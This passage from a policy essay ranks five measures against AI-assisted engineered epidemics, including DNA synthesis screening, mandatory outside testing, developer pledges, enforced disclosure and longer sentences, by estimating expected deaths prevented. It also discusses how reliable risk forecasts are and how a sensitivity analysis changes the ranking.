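| Law, most misusers switch models | 100% | 100% | 30% | 255 |
| Voluntary, most misusers switch models | 80% | 50% | 30% | 102 |

On these numbers, a law that attackers can get round by changing models does worse than a voluntary scheme that they can't.

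But 255 is too low, because someone who switches models still needs DNA. Model safeguards and DNA screening together leave 32% of the risk, but the forecasts don't show how much each contributes. If the two are equally effective and work independently, each alone would remove 43% of the risk and leave 57%, since 0.57 × 0.57 is about 0.32. If 70% of misusers switch models, the model safeguards remove only 13% of the risk, but screening still removes 43% of what remains. The law then prevents about 635 deaths a year. It is therefore better to apply the formula to each measure separately than to a whole package.

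All of these results depend on AI giving novices a great deal of help. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. In the group that could use mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group that had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

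The trial is weak evidence of how much today's models would help, because they are far more capable than the models it tested. But if the yearly risk were only 0.2% and AI added nothing to it, screening that removed 43% of that risk would prevent about 86 deaths a year. Model safeguards would prevent almost none, because there would be no dangerous help to block.

### Ranking five instruments

The table below uses the same method to compare different kinds of policy. It starts from 1,250 expected deaths a year, based on a 1.25% annual risk of a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people. In the table, outside testing includes a regulator's power to block a release, and enforced disclosure means a law like California's SB 53.

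| Instrument | Acts on | Coverage (assumed) | Compliance (assumed) | Effect (assumed) | Not displaced (assumed) | Expected deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory DNA screening | DNA providers | 80% | 90% | 43% | 70% | 271 |
| Mandatory outside testing | Developers | 80% | 90% | 43% | 30% | 116 |
| Pledge to safeguard models | Developers | 80% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 30 |
| Enforced disclosure | Developers | 80% | 90% | 10% | 30% | 27 |
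| Longer sentences for misuse | Malicious users | 90% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 23 |

The 80% coverage figure for DNA screening is again IFP's target. The 90% compliance figure comes from *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), which sets a goal for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. Both figures may be too optimistic for a new law.

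The other inputs are rougher guesses. The pledge has a smaller effect than testing because companies tend to promise what they already planned to do. Disclosure has an even smaller effect because publishing a test result doesn't block an attacker. For longer prison sentences, compliance means the share of attackers deterred by the extra punishment, which is probably small because mass murder already carries the heaviest penalties in most countries.

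DNA screening prevents the most catastrophic harm because it still works when attackers switch models. A binding rule isn't always better than a voluntary one. Enforced disclosure does no better than the voluntary pledge because, although more developers comply with it, what it requires is less useful.

#### What would reverse the order

The most important input is the share of misusers who can switch to an open-weight model. With the other inputs fixed, the number of deaths outside testing prevents each year is 387 times the share who can't switch. Testing prevents more deaths than DNA screening if that share is above 70%, and fewer than longer sentences if it is below about 6%. An agreement that kept the most dangerous models closed everywhere would make every rule for developers more valuable, while a new open-weight model could make the same rules nearly useless even if every company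 followed them.

The benefit of DNA screening depends more on which countries take part. If only the United States and the European Union required it, coverage would be 36% and screening would prevent about 122 deaths, almost the same number as testing.

Simple multiplication also overstates the benefit of partial screening, because an attacker turned away by one provider can try another. The earlier model of repeated orders accounts for this. With the same inputs, it reduces the estimate of deaths prevented from 271 to about 220 at 80% coverage, and from 122 to about 78 at 36%. Testing would then prevent more deaths than screening limited to the United States and Europe.

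### When to count the chance of enactment

These figures exclude the chance that a policy becomes law. As with RAND's ranking, including it would mislead a legislator who wants to know which policy works best.

This example assumes a 90% chance of adoption for the pledge, 40% for DNA screening and 15% for outside testing. Multiplying the number of deaths each policy would prevent by its chance of adoption gives 27 for the pledge, 108 for screening and 17 for testing. The pledge now ranks above testing, although testing would prevent almost four times as many deaths if adopted.

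The combined ranking can also mislead campaigners, who need to know how much their work would raise a policy's chance of adoption. That may be very little for a pledge that companies are about to sign anyway. If a year's campaigning raised the pledge's chance of adoption from 90% to 92%, it would prevent an expected 0.6 more deaths per year. Raising the chance for testing from 15% to 20% would prevent 5.8 more, and raising it for screening from 40% to 45% would prevent about 14 more.

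A DNA screening law may be becoming more likely to pass, though that doesn't change how well screening would work. Hopkins attributes the political momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and biosecurity incidents. Bills are before both chambers of Congress, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

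### Effects the formula leaves out

#### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

A weak law may make a stronger one easier to pass. It can give regulators staff and experience, show who is training large models, and uncover frightening incidents. But it can also reduce demand for a stronger law, because opponents can say that a law already covers the problem. Supporting a weak bill also uses some of campaigners' limited time, although this matters little if there is no stronger bill they could support instead.

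OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 within a year of the law taking effect, which seems to support the hopeful view that weak laws lead to stronger ones. But the request followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have mattered more than the existing law. It is generally hard to tell whether a weak law caused a stronger one or growing public concern caused both.

Psychologists have studied whether individuals who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence, with some results in the opposite direction. Even a consistent effect might not carry over to legislatures, where different people may vote on the two laws.

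In the table, enforced disclosure prevents 27 deaths a year and mandatory testing prevents 116. Passing a disclosure law would therefore do more harm than good if it made a testing law more than 23 percentage points less likely. It would be worth twice as much as the table shows if it made a testing law 23 points more likely.

#### Information from disclosure

Disclosure can also help governments choose better policies later. Suppose that legislators have time to pass either DNA screening or outside testing, and think it equally likely that 10% or 70% of misusers can switch models. Testing would prevent 348 deaths a year if 10% can switch and 116 if 70% can, an average of 232. Screening would prevent 271, so they choose screening.

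If developers' reports on attempted misuse showed which case was true, legislators could choose testing when only 10% can switch and screening otherwise. The average number of deaths prevented would then rise from 271 to 310, a gain of 39, compared with the 27 deaths that disclosure prevents directly. This gain depends on the reports containing that information and on legislators acting on it, but confidential incident reports might never reach the people who draft the next bill.

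#### Lost benefits

A safety rule can also delay useful products, and a closed model is harder for outside researchers to study or adapt. To compare these losses with deaths prevented, Righetti values each prevented death at about $8.75 million, the kind of figure US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis.

At that value, the 271 deaths prevented by DNA screening are worth about $2.4 billion a year. Checking a customer by hand costs about $14, so DNA providers would have to check around 170 million orders a year before the cost exceeded the benefit.

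The case for testing is less clear. Preventing 116 deaths a year is worth about $1 billion. A month's delay could cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue about $208 million, so ten such delays a year across the industry, an assumed number, would cost $2.1 billion. Lost revenue differs from the loss to society because some customers would buy from another company. Still, on these figures, testing might not be worth the delays if the epidemic killed 100,000 people. If it killed 2.5 million, testing would be worth about $25 billion a year, far more than the delays would cost.

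### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would object to giving legislators such numbers. They argue that a forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Human extinction from AI has no similar past events and no reliable theory, so only judgement is left, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

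A forecaster's good track record is little evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the two would differ on so few events, and by so little in score, that reliably showing which was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

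They also argue on moral grounds that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that an expert's hunch isn't enough for a burdensome measure such as restricting open models.

Their objection is strongest against estimates of extinction, but part of it applies to epidemics. Historical records of natural pandemics give some idea of how many people an engineered one might kill, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can consult decades of incident data, while the rate of attempted, sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero.

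Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the lone-attacker model, and their uncertainty grew at each stage. Their typical range spanned a factor of 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

New evidence can reduce this disagreement. Before the laboratory trial, the middle half of forecasts of the probability of a large outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues found a notably narrower range after the trial. But the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may have come from copying, and the narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate.

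#### Rules that depend on forecasts

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes making forecasts more reliable and then basing legal requirements on them. An outside body would run several AI forecasting models with access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of precisely defined disasters if the developer continued as planned. One such disaster is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people within a year of a particular model's release. If the probability passed a set limit, the developer would have to pause until the estimated probability of disaster if it resumed had fallen and stayed lower.

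A rule that applies only after a model demonstrates a dangerous ability may take effect too late. One reason to use forecasts is that they can trigger action before then.

Abaluck agrees that forecasters need to prove themselves first, and proposes testing them on more frequent events, such as performance on biology benchmarks and security failures short of disaster. In June 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the median member of the public, but worse than superforecasters. Good results on frequent events would be useful evidence that a forecaster understands AI development, but they wouldn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, whose imaginary forecaster also does well on ordinary events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on an expert workshop, also calls checking such estimates against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

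An accurate forecast of this kind shows that someone should act, but it can't rank policies because it gives only the risk if a developer continues as planned. Abaluck acknowledges that decision-makers would learn more from forecasts of how the risk changes under different rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of 1.25% with 0.4% is such a forecast, though for only one package.

### What a rough ranking can still show

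A legislator can rank the five policies without knowing the probability of an epidemic, because they all address the same harm and their estimates all start from 1,250 expected deaths. If the true figure were a hundred times higher or lower, every result would change by the same factor and the order would stay the same, as long as the policies' other inputs didn't change.

The ranking of policies can change if the source of the risk changes. If AI adds little to the danger, rules for developers prevent less harm, but DNA screening still works. The probability of a catastrophe also matters when a government compares an epidemic with a different catastrophe or decides how much to spend on prevention overall. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave two estimates that could justify very different budgets: a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more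 than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid.

Errors in coverage, compliance, effect and displacement don't cancel in this way. Suppose each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the true value, and the errors are independent. There would then be about a 97% chance that DNA screening, estimated to prevent 271 deaths, prevents more than enforced disclosure, estimated at 27. The chance that it prevents more than outside testing, estimated at 116, would be only about 76%. The ranking of the pledge and enforced disclosure would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

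If legislators know these inputs only roughly, they can trust a tenfold difference between two policies but not a twofold one. When the difference is small, they would do better to compare the policies' costs or learn more about the input that determines which policy ranks higher. Here, studying how many misusers switch models would help more than another survey on the probability of an epidemic.

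Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and are worth having even if the risk is negligible. Of the five instruments, DNA screening comes closest to meeting this standard, because it is cheap and works whether or not the attacker used AI. A ban on open-weight models is much harder to defend by this standard. It would greatly burden legitimate users from the start, and would prevent many deaths only if AI greatly increased the risk and nearly every country with a capable developer adopted the ban.
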